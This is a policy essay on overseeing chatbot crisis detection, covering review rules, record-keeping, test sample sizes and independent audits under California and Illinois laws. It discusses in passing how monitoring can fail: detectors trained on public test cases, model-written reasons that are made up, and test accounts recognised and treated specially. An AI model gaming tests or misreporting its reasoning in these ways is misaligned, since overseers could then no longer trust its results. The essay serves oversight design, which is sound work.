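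For a chatbot's own replies, a limit in seconds is less useful than a limit on how much the user can read before the system stops the text. The strictest rule would allow no prohibited text on the screen, which means holding back part of every reply while the system checks it. That is reasonable for instructions on self-harm, but an operator could check a reply for flattery after sending it and correct the next one.

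### Responses and human decisions

A fixed list of responses for each level of severity would let users know what to expect and let a regulator compare operators. But it can also force a bad decision, such as notifying a violent parent. The standard could set a minimum response for each level and let a trained reviewer depart from it if they record the reason in writing.

A standard also has to specify which responses need a reviewer. *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance*, an essay collection from the policy institute Chatham House (2024), describes one method, an "ethical AI matrix" that rates a decision as low, medium or high on its complexity, the size of its impact, and the need to explain it. Depending on the ratings, an organisation may automate the decision, must provide human oversight or a means of challenge, or shouldn't use AI for it. A film recommendation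 rates low on all three factors, and a court verdict rates high.

The matrix seems more useful for rating individual responses than whole chatbots. Showing a helpline number has little impact if the system is wrong, so software can do it alone. Calling the police depends on context, can do serious harm and needs an explanation, so a person should decide, even if software raised the alarm. Messaging a trusted contact falls in between. Since most responses are less clear-cut than films and verdicts, the standard should rate each response rather than leave this to operators.

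The essay also cites AI researcher Andrew Ng's rule of thumb that a task suits automation if a person could do it with less than a second of thought. A person could recognize the danger in "I'm going to kill myself tonight" that quickly, but would need longer to decide whether a murder scene is fiction or a plan.

Repeated signs of danger should lead to a human decision too, even if none of them is severe. The standard must also specify what happens when no reviewer is free. An automatic call to the police would defeat the purpose of human review, but doing nothing could result in a death. A reasonable default would be to offer the user a direct connection to a crisis line and alert a second reviewer.

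### Records and the "ethical black box"

*The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, so that investigators could find out how and why an accident happened. Winfield later explained that the proposal covered AIs as well as robots (*Back to Robot Coding part 2*, Robohub, 2021). His team developed and tested several recorders, including ones for two small robots (*A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box*, Robohub, 2022).

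The resulting draft, which Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) published in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, specifies the format of every record. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect what the robot does. Some fields would suit a chatbot with few changes:

| Draft for social robots | What a chatbot would need |
|---|---|
| Text input and text reply, both optional | Both required, including replies that the system blocked |
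| Decision code, with an optional reason | Required, with the score, the threshold and the detector's version |
| Contact details of a responsible person | The same, plus the supplier of any outside detector |
| Simple checksum for each record | A signature that reveals later changes |
| New records overwrite the oldest when storage is full | Deletion according to age and severity |

The record of the student's conversation about sleep should include the 0.15 that her message scored for self-harm, even though it was below the threshold. If the operator logs only alarms, an investigator can't tell whether a missed case scored just below the threshold or far below it. The system should record the rule and the score even when a model supplies a written reason, since such reasons are sometimes made up.

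The draft's checksum can reveal accidental damage, but someone who alters a record could calculate a matching checksum. Catapang's system instead produces a signed record of each decision, with the measured value, the threshold, the time and a digital fingerprint of the supporting files.

Deciding how long to keep records is harder. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) proposes that the black box record the internal state of a robot's ethical governor, but leaves open how much time the data should cover and how to protect privacy. After a robot knocks somebody over, an investigator may need only the last few hours of data. But Adam Raine's conversations went on for months, and a recorder that kept only the newest data could have overwritten the first signs of danger.

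Keeping everything would solve this, but it would create a permanent archive of intimate conversations. Keeping only flagged conversations would be much less intrusive, but nobody could study the cases that the system missed. A compromise might be to delete ordinary conversations after 30 days and keep those with a serious flag for three years, the minimum that California will require after a crisis notice about a child. Operators could also keep a small random sample from users who agree. Scores without text are safer to store, but they record only the system's decisions and leave out the text needed to check them.

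### Appeals and incident reports

The Chatham House collection asks whether people harmed by AI have "meaningful, feasible and effective remedies". Chatbot users should at least be able to challenge a ban, a wrong age estimate or a stored note about their safety, and get an answer from a person who didn't make the first decision. They also need to know what kind of rule the system applied. Operators can fairly withhold the exact threshold, because somebody planning an attack could use it to avoid detection.

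An appeal can't undo a message to a parent or a visit from the police, so the user needs a chance to object before such a response, unless the delay would endanger someone. Appeals also give biased information about the system's errors, because users it missed have no decision to appeal. An operator that adjusted its thresholds only in response to appeals would gradually miss more people.

Incident reports can correct some of that bias if the standard defines incidents broadly enough. Deaths and serious injuries are obvious candidates. Winfield and colleagues also want investigators to examine near misses, which for a chatbot could include a suicidal message that the system did not detect but a friend noticed. Since additional reports create work and spread private information, the standard could require individual reports for serious harm and yearly totals for near misses.

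Without a duty to report, outsiders have to rely on the press and on what companies choose to disclose. In the AI Incident Database's *Chatbot developers*, the summary of the Tumbler Ridge shooting consists mostly of statements by OpenAI and details marked "reportedly". A standard could require both a short notice within 72 hours and a full account later, since a quick report may contain mistakes and a complete one can take months.

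Total harm reports can also mislead, because they don't account for how heavily a chatbot is used. One of Catapang's examples tolerates five harm reports a month. For the chatbot in another of his examples, which receives 20 million queries a month, that would be one report per 4 million queries. He also suggests a harm rate per 10,000 interactions, weighted by severity, which allows fairer comparisons between large and small services. But if a severe incident counts as ten mild ones, one suicide attempt raises the rate as much as ten rude replies, so severe incidents also need a separate count.

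### A sample clause

The clause below is an illustration and doesn't come from any existing standard.

For example, a standard could define a case of suicidal intent as a conversation in which a user states in earnest that they intend to kill themselves. The system would catch a case if it showed the user a direct way to reach a crisis service no later than the chatbot's next reply. In each language the chatbot supports, the system would have to miss fewer than 1% of cases and flag fewer than 5% of harmless conversations about death. An independent tester would have to confirm with 95% confidence that the system meets both limits, using conversations the operator hasn't seen.

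To check the limit on missed cases, suppose that the system really misses 1% of them. It has a 0.99 chance of catching any one case and a 0.99ⁿ chance of catching *n* cases in a row. The tester wants such a system to pass no more than 5% of the time:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The tester therefore needs 299 cases, and the system has to catch them all. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the same number for tests of harmful replies. The 95% refers to the reliability of the test, not the chance that a system that passes is safe.

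If the system misses even one case, 299 are no longer enough. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a paper on laser sensors, makes the same point about its version of the formula.

| Limit on missed cases | Cases needed if the system misses none | Cases needed if it misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

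The Ash study's result would not have met the limit, even though its two layers together missed three of roughly 536 known cases, or 0.6%. With three misses, a test needs 773 cases to show that the rate is below 1%.

A short test can also be unfair to good systems. A system that misses only 0.1% of cases would fail the 299-case test about 26% of the time. A longer test costs more but largely avoids this problem. With 773 cases and three misses allowed, the same system would pass 99% of the time, while a system that misses 1% would still have only a 5% chance of passing.

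The limit on false positives is essential, because a system that showed a helpline number after every message would catch all 299 cases. To check the limit, the tester could run the system on 500 harmless conversations that mention death, such as conversations about grief, discussions of novels, and jokes. If the system flags no more than 16 of them, the tester can be 95% confident that the true false-positive rate for such conversations is below 5%.

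### Independent and representative cases

The calculation works only if the cases are independent. If a tester rewrites one message in ten ways, a detector that classifies the first version correctly will probably classify the others correctly too, so these don't count as ten independent cases.

Repeating a test doesn't create new cases either. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran each prompt 20 times on a small language model to see whether it refused harmful requests. A single run matched the overall result for only 92.5% of prompts, and the paper recommends at least three runs per prompt. Repeated runs help explain a particular failure, but a standard shouldn't count a case as caught because the system caught it in two runs out of three, since a real user gets only one. Running 299 different cases once each gives a better estimate of how often users go undetected.

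The test cases must also resemble what people really write. Suppose 80% of the test cases are blunt statements and 20% are less direct, but 60% of real cases are less direct. A detector that catches every blunt statement and misses 5% of the others would miss 1% of the test cases and 3% of the real ones. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes how testers can correct for this by weighting each type of case according to its frequency in real use. Those frequencies are hard to find out because detectors tend to miss the less direct messages.

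### Rare harms and several languages

For a limit of 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000 cases with no misses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* reviewed eight public test suites, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. Another, StrongREJECT, has 313, and a model that gave a harmful reply to one prompt in a thousand would have a 73% chance of passing it with no failures. A standard that set a 0.1% limit would therefore need larger tests.

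Rarity also makes cases hard to collect. If a harm occurs in one conversation in 10,000, reviewers would have to read about 3 million random conversations to find 299 cases. They could use the detector to find likely cases, but the test would leave out those the detector misses. Clinicians could write the cases themselves, which is quicker and protects users' privacy, but real users may write differently. For very rare harms, a standard will probably have to rely on process rules and incident reports.

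Each additional language requires more test cases. If only 30 of the 299 cases are in Indonesian and the system catches them all, the tester can conclude only that it misses fewer than about 10% of Indonesian cases. Testing twenty languages with 299 cases each would require 5,980 cases. If the rule allows no misses, a system that misses one case in a thousand in every language would have a 0.25% chance of passing in all twenty.

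The standard could allow a few misses in longer tests, or set a temporary limit of 5% for languages with few speakers, which would take only 59 cases to test. The looser limit would protect those speakers less, but companies might withdraw a language altogether if no operator could show it had met a stricter one. Operators should at least have to tell users which languages they have tested.

### Updates and secret test cases

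Many chatbots change several times a year, and a test result applies only to the version that the tester examined. If an operator tested six harms in 20 languages after each of 12 updates a year, it would need 430,560 fresh cases. A standard therefore has to separate changes that could affect detection from those that couldn't:

| Change | Suggested test |
|---|---|
| New chatbot model, detector or threshold | Full test |
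| New language or age group | Full test for that group |
| Edited policy or system prompt | Short test of the harms that the edit concerns |
| New design for the crisis notice | Check that users can see and use it |
| No change for a year | Full test, because users' language may have changed |

Catapang's proposal makes the check part of the release process. A version that breaches a limit can't go live, and the operator returns to the last version that passed. Kandikatla and Radeljić likewise call for formal approval of each release and a procedure for reversing it. Such a rule could delay urgent repairs. If an operator learns that teenagers have adopted a new code word for self-harm, the repair shouldn't have to wait weeks for a full test. The standard could let the operator release the repair after a short test and complete the full one within two weeks.

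Frequent tests also give a poor system more chances to pass by luck. A system that misses 1% of cases has about a 5% chance of passing each test, so after 14 attempts with fresh cases, it is slightly more likely than not to have passed at least once. The tester should count failed attempts and demand more evidence after each one.

The rules must not change during the test either. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests language models on Australian clinical policy, reports raising its pass mark from 90% to 95% after the results of an earlier version were known. It also sets no maximum number of questions, so repeatedly checking the result as questions are added increases the chance of a wrong verdict.

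Public test cases lose their value because developers can train a detector on them, either deliberately or accidentally, by collecting text from the internet. A detector that has memorised all 299 cases will catch them all but may still miss the next real user. Keeping the cases secret prevents this but makes errors harder to find. *AusClinBench* has only 142 questions, and two wrong entries in its answer key could change the verdict on the leading model from undecided to a fail. Under a standard, the definitions, the method and a few examples could be public while the current cases stay secret. Once the tester replaces a set, it could publish the old one so that outsiders can check the labels.

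## Who could audit real-time oversight, and what would they check?

Limits on missed cases and false alarms mean little if only the operator checks whether it meets them. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes California's Adam's Law as the only US law that requires operators of companion chatbots to undergo independent child safety audits. But an auditor could meet all of the law's requirements without reading any conversations.

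### What Adam's Law requires

An operator that lets children use a companion chatbot needs its first audit by January 1, 2029, or before it first releases such a chatbot, whichever is later. Further audits follow every two years. Operators with revenue below $500 million in the previous year are exempt until 2032. One audit can cover several comparable chatbots.

The law's duties towards children start in July 2027. A large operator can then go 18 months without an audit, and a smaller one can go four and a half years, even if it has $400 million in revenue and millions of teenage users.

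The operator also needs an audit before a substantial modification, but only if its own risk assessment shows that the change increases the risk to children. An operator that updates its chatbot every month could release 24 versions between two regular audits without an extra audit if its assessments found no added risk. For a chatbot launched after 2028, the first audit comes before any child has used it, so there are no real conversations to examine until the second audit.

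The enacted text includes neither annual audits nor professional standards for auditors set by the attorney general. The July version of the bill had both, according to California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a related bill.

According to the text on GovBuddy, the audit assesses the "internal controls, processes, and systems" that the operator needs in order to comply with the law. The auditor's report must describe the operator's policies, whether the operator followed them, how it tested its safeguards, and any material deviations from the law. The operator must give the auditor "all documentation reasonably necessary" for the audit, but may require the auditor to read it on the operator's premises and may restrict notes and copies.

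### What the documents leave out

Suppose an operator's protocol requires the chatbot to show a crisis-line button whenever a child's self-harm score passes 0.7. The auditor reads the protocol, the minutes of the meeting where clinicians approved it, and the results of an internal test in which the detector found 97% of cases, and sees no apparent problem.

Meanwhile, an update in March has lowered the detector's scores, and teenagers have started using a code word that it doesn't recognise. The button is below the edge of the screen on small phones. The auditor might learn about the button, because the law requires operators to test their safety features with children and parents every two years, starting by 2028. The auditor could miss the other two failures even if every document is accurate.

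An auditor could argue that conversation logs count as documentation. Without records of crises, it is hard to judge whether an operator followed its crisis protocol. But the audit provisions don't mention conversations, test accounts or access to the chatbot's model, and an operator could cite children's privacy as a reason not to share the logs.

The logs might not exist. Operators must preserve a child's conversations only after a crisis notice, or when they know of a death or serious self-harm. If the detector missed a suicidal child and nobody told the operator that the child had died or been seriously hurt, the operator may already have deleted the conversation.

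### California's register of auditors

The legislature enacted two versions of the audit section. The first applies if a separate law, AB 1405, has not taken effect by January 1, 2027, and the second applies if it has. The governor signed AB 1405 in time for it to take effect on that date, so the second version will probably apply.

That version leaves the rules on auditors' independence to AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. The change makes some requirements weaker and one stronger:

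| Subject | First version of the audit section | Second version with AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial ties | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | No interest that would reasonably be expected to impair independence |
| Fees that depend on the result | Banned | Not mentioned, though the general rule on independence probably rules them out |
| Signature | The lead auditor certifies the results under penalty of perjury | The auditor signs a statement that the audit followed AB 1405 |
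| Gaps in the audit | The report describes the method and the information reviewed | The report describes what the auditor didn't assess and what access was missing |

The last row could matter a lot because an auditor who never got to see a conversation would have to say so in the report. But the operator's summary for the attorney general can leave this out.

From January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may offer or conduct audits of whether an AI system's controls comply with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). To register, auditors submit a list of the laws they audit under, any certifications, and a standard procedure that includes the basis for any claims about its accuracy. They don't have to pass an exam, and the state must publish a notice that registration isn't an endorsement. Anyone can report misconduct to the state, which can investigate an auditor and remove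 it from the register.

Auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", but none exists yet for crisis detection in conversations. Two registered auditors could therefore test the same chatbot in different ways and reach opposite conclusions while both complying with the law.

The law also bars auditors from evaluating their own work. They can't assign anyone who had a material role at the operator in the matter under audit in the past 12 months. Nobody working on the audit may negotiate for a job with the operator during the audit. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from working for the operator for 12 months afterwards, but the enacted text allows them to apply for a job there as soon as the audit is finished.

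The first audits may also escape AB 1405's independence rules, which apply to registered auditors. Those audits are due by January 1, 2029, so operators may well commission them in 2028, but the register may not open until the due date itself. The second version of Adam's Law has no detailed rules of its own, so if the register isn't open in time, the first audits might have to meet little more than the law's definition, which calls for an "independent third-party auditor". The state could prevent this by opening the register early.

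Licensed accountants must register too, but they can satisfy the rules on independence and reporting by following their own profession's standards. If the state finds they broke the rules, California's accountancy board investigates. Accountants are used to managing conflicts of interest, but few could judge whether a reply would help a suicidal teenager.

### Voluntary verification and the courts

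California enacted SB 813 without the standards commission the bill had proposed. Instead, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". These are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The companies they assess may pay them market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

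No company has to hire an auditor. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework voluntary and flexible. The main incentive to hire one arises in lawsuits. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

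This protects operators much less than a safe harbour would. A family could still argue that an operator with a good audit had ignored repeated warnings, and the court would have to weigh the audit against that claim. The wording is odd, though, because it refers to the audit having taken place, not to its result. An operator might cite an audit as evidence of care even if the auditor found serious problems, though the family's lawyers would presumably then ask for the findings.

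The agency must also convene working groups to help identify standards. The groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Clinicians and people who have been through a crisis with a chatbot can take part, but the law doesn't guarantee them a place.

### Audits under other rules

Illinois has a stricter audit law for a different problem, the safety of frontier models, which are the most advanced AI models. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the law, SB 315, as the first in any state to require independent safety audits of these models. The governor signed it in July 2026. From 2028, developers of frontier models must hire an auditor every year if their revenue is above $500 million.

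Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors get access to "all materials reasonably necessary", a broader term than California's "documentation". Developers must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

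However, the act covers catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, certain acts without human oversight, or a model evading control. A chatbot that failed 60 suicidal users on 60 different days wouldn't meet this definition. Adam's Law accepts an audit done for another law only if the scope is substantially similar, so a company covered by both laws would probably need two audits.

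International standards also cover auditors. ISO (2025) describes ISO/IEC 42006, published that July, as a set of extra requirements for bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) explains that auditors need specific competence criteria because this certification market is new. The criteria help a customer choose a competent certifier, but the certificate covers only the company's management of AI, not the accuracy of its detectors.

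The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess systemic risks and undergo independent audits (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). The Act is a precedent for outside checks on widely used services, but it isn't specific to AI, and a typical companion app would be neither a very large platform nor a search engine.

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed broader access for independent evaluators. Its framework, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, would let them use a developer's most capable models, read its unredacted risk reports and ask questions. They would publish their own review, which could criticise the developer's conduct but not reveal confidential information. The proposal is about severe risks from advanced AI, but an auditor of chatbot conversations would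 need much the same rights, including the right to talk to the chatbot, so that they didn't have to rely on the operator's description of it.

### Five ways to audit a chatbot

Each of the methods below detects some failures that the others miss.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading documents | Missing procedures, untrained staff, unapproved changes | Failures that nobody recorded | Low |
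| Sampling logs | Missed cases, false alarms, poor decisions by reviewers | Deleted conversations, and users who left without saying why | High, because strangers read private conversations |
| Unannounced test conversations | What a user would really see, and how long help takes | Situations the testers didn't think of | Almost none |
| Rerunning old conversations | Damage caused by an update | New kinds of harm | High with real conversations, low with invented ones |
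| Continuous reporting | Sudden changes between audits | Failures that were there from the start | Low for totals, higher for small groups |

#### Sampling logs

Missed cases are so rare that a random sample will usually contain none. If the detector left 1,000,000 conversations unflagged and 420 of them involved a person at risk, a random sample of 500 would contain, on average, about 0.2 of those 420 conversations.

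The auditor can do much better by using the detector's scores to choose which conversations to review. Suppose 20,000 of the unflagged conversations scored between 0.3 and 0.7, just below the threshold. Clinicians read 500 of them, which takes about 42 hours at five minutes each, and find 10 people at risk. At that 2% rate, the detector would have missed an estimated 400 people in this range. The estimate is useful even though, with so few cases, the true number could be anywhere from about 190 to 730.

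This shortcut fails when the detector is confidently wrong. The Raine family alleges that this happened with Adam's last photograph. The Ash researchers avoided this by having a separate language model screen every conversation. An auditor could run such a model on the operator's servers, which would keep most conversations away from human readers.

Logs also need to cover enough time. If the operator deletes ordinary conversations after 30 days and the auditor comes every two years, the auditor can read about 4% of what users wrote since the last visit. An operator that knew the date could hire extra reviewers for the month before it. Unannounced visits, or a small random sample of conversations saved every week, would make this harder.

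#### Unannounced tests

Sending test conversations to the live service checks everything a user would experience, including the crisis notice and the human reviewers. The auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Open accounts that look ordinary. Some belong to invented children and are linked to a "parent" account that the auditor also controls.
2. Use them for a few weeks to talk about homework, films and other harmless subjects.
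3. Send the test messages at different times, including nights and weekends.
4. Record what appears on the screen, and when a notice reaches the "parent".
5. Tell the operator afterwards which accounts were tests, so that it can compare the results with its logs and remove them from its statistics.

The second step matters because an operator could otherwise recognise the test accounts and give them special treatment. Fifty new accounts that all mention suicide in their first message would be easy to pick out. The accounts also shouldn't share a payment card or an internet connection.

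Tests take up reviewers' time that real users might need. If each of the 299 cases in the previous section's sample clause went to a reviewer for five minutes, the reviews would take about 25 hours. Spreading the tests over several months would reduce the risk that a real user has to wait. Tests involving threats to other people are more dangerous because the operator might call the police. A regulator could keep a confidential list of test accounts that the operator must check before calling. The test would then end just before the call, with every earlier step already recorded.

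This method can also detect discrimination, which checking a single conversation can't do. Suppose the auditor writes 300 messages from people in distress and sends each one in standard English and in a dialect. The chatbot offers a crisis line in response to 291 of the standard English messages and 273 of the dialect messages. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, and the auditor would have found it without learning any real user's dialect.

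Testing for dependence takes much longer, because an auditor might have to chat from the same account every day for months before a pattern appeared. Software could play the user in these chats.

#### Rerunning old conversations

After an update, the auditor can run the new version on stored conversations for which clinicians have already agreed on the right response. The auditor should compare results case by case as well as in total. Suppose the old and new detectors each catch 950 of 1,000 stored cases. The new one may still miss 40 cases that the old one caught, while catching 40 that the old one missed. If most of the newly missed messages came from young teenagers, the update has made the chatbot more dangerous for them.

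The method is fast enough to use after every release. It works best for detectors, because the text they judge stays the same. It is weaker for the chatbot's own replies, because the user in a stored conversation can't react to a new answer. As with any test set, the auditor should keep some cases secret.

Real conversations make the best test material, but keeping them for years means storing sensitive records of people in crisis. Operators could ask users for permission once the crisis has passed. Clinicians could also rewrite the conversations and change the personal details, though this might remove the clue that made a case difficult.

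#### Continuous reporting

Weekly figures can reveal a problem long before the next audit. Suppose an operator with a steady number of users makes about 1,000 crisis referrals a week. The weekly figure would usually vary by chance between about 940 and 1,060. If it falls to 850 in the week after an update, the detector may have become worse, or the update may have removed false alarms. The auditor should read some conversations or send test messages to find out which.

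Colorado's draft rules would require such figures once a year, which is too slow for a chatbot that changes monthly. Weekly totals wouldn't intrude much on privacy as long as the groups were large. But if a report showed one referral among 13-year-olds who write in Icelandic, a classmate might guess who it was. The operator produces the figures itself, so the auditor has to check how it counts them.

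### What earlier audits found

The evidence on whether audits make services safer is thin. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites three cases in which people examined an algorithm and found a real problem:

- An audit of American Airlines' booking software, which other airlines used from the 1980s, found that it listed American's flights first even when they were longer or more expensive. The airline's president defended this in a congressional investigation, and regulations later addressed it.
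- In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime, rated Black people as riskier than white people even after controlling for factors such as age and earlier crimes.
- In 2020, Twitter users noticed that its tool for cropping photos favoured white faces over Black ones. Twitter later confirmed this.

A journalist or a group of users started two of the three investigations, and no law required them to. In each case, investigators could compare what the software did for different people or companies, which supports using paired test messages. But the committee chose these cases as successes, so they don't show how often audits miss a problem or whether a company changes anything afterwards.

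The committee also warns that testing is difficult when outsiders can see only what a customer sees. A tester can see that a chatbot didn't offer a crisis line, but not whether the detector missed the message or a reviewer dismissed the alarm. The auditor needs the logs as well as the test results to know whether to recommend a better detector or better training for reviewers.

### Who pays, chooses and sees the report

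Under the California and Illinois laws, the company chooses and pays its auditor. Auditors therefore have a reason to be lenient, because a harsh report could lose them the next contract. That incentive remains even if they are banned from having financial interests and their fee doesn't depend on the result.

Anthropic's June proposal suggested government or pooled funding for audits. For example, ten operators could each pay $300,000 into a fund, and the attorney general could use the $3 million to assign an auditor to each by lot. An auditor who criticised one operator would have the same chance of work the following year. Operators could object that the lottery might assign them somebody who doesn't understand their system, so the fund would have to admit only auditors with the right skills. That requirement seems worth accepting, because the lottery would remove the strongest reason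 to write a mild report.

Adam's Law also keeps most of the report private:

| Reader | What they get | When |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The full report | When the auditor finishes |
| Attorney general | A summary by the operator | Within 30 business days |
| Attorney general, if there is cause | The report, with redactions for trade secrets and privacy | Within 30 business days of the request |
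| Public | A high-level summary | Within 90 days |

The operator writes both summaries. One of its officers has to attest that the summary for the attorney general is accurate, but not under penalty of perjury. That summary must cover any material deviations from the law, which would give the attorney general a reason to request the full report, but a dishonest operator could leave them out. The full report stays confidential even after the attorney general receives it, although prosecutors can use it to enforce the law.

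Illinois's approach of publishing a redacted report is better for users and would let researchers check the auditor's methods, but it is riskier for the company. Cooley, which advises AI developers, warns that audit reports could guide regulators and become evidence in lawsuits. A company that fears this may press for vague wording or give its auditor as little as possible. AB 1405's rule that auditors must report gaps in their access would be a good remedy if the public could also read about those gaps.

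### Are there enough auditors?

In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called today's system of AI auditing "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures, rules for auditors' conduct and resources for complex audits. These groups have an interest in avoiding audits, but their complaint about procedures is hard to dispute. Their argument is also partly circular, because few people will train to audit chatbots until somebody has to hire them. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the Illinois delay until 2028 gives the field about a year and a half to build expertise.

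Finding auditors with the right mix of skills may be harder than finding enough of them. Suppose 40 operators are large enough to need an audit under Adam's Law, and each audit takes five people three months. The audits would take 50 person-years, so 50 full-time auditors could finish them in one year. But each team would need an engineer who understands detectors, a statistician to design the samples, a clinician to judge the replies and somebody who knows how to examine a company's records. Accounting firms and certification bodies mainly have people who can examine records. AI testing companies have engineers and statisticians, and hospitals and universities have clinicians who have probably never audited a company.

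AB 1405 requires an audit team to have the necessary skills collectively, so these organisations could work together. The cost of registration could discourage the smaller ones. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports the state's estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the register. If 50 auditors split that equally, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The law only caps fees at the cost of running the register, so the legislature could pay part of it and charge university groups and charities less.

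Regulators could also do some of the auditing themselves. Unannounced tests don't require access to the operator's servers, so the attorney general's office could hire a few clinicians to write test messages and send them to the chatbot. The operator wouldn't choose the testers, pay them or get their report first. The office could then compare the results with the operator's summary of its own audit, and a large difference would be a good reason to request the full report.
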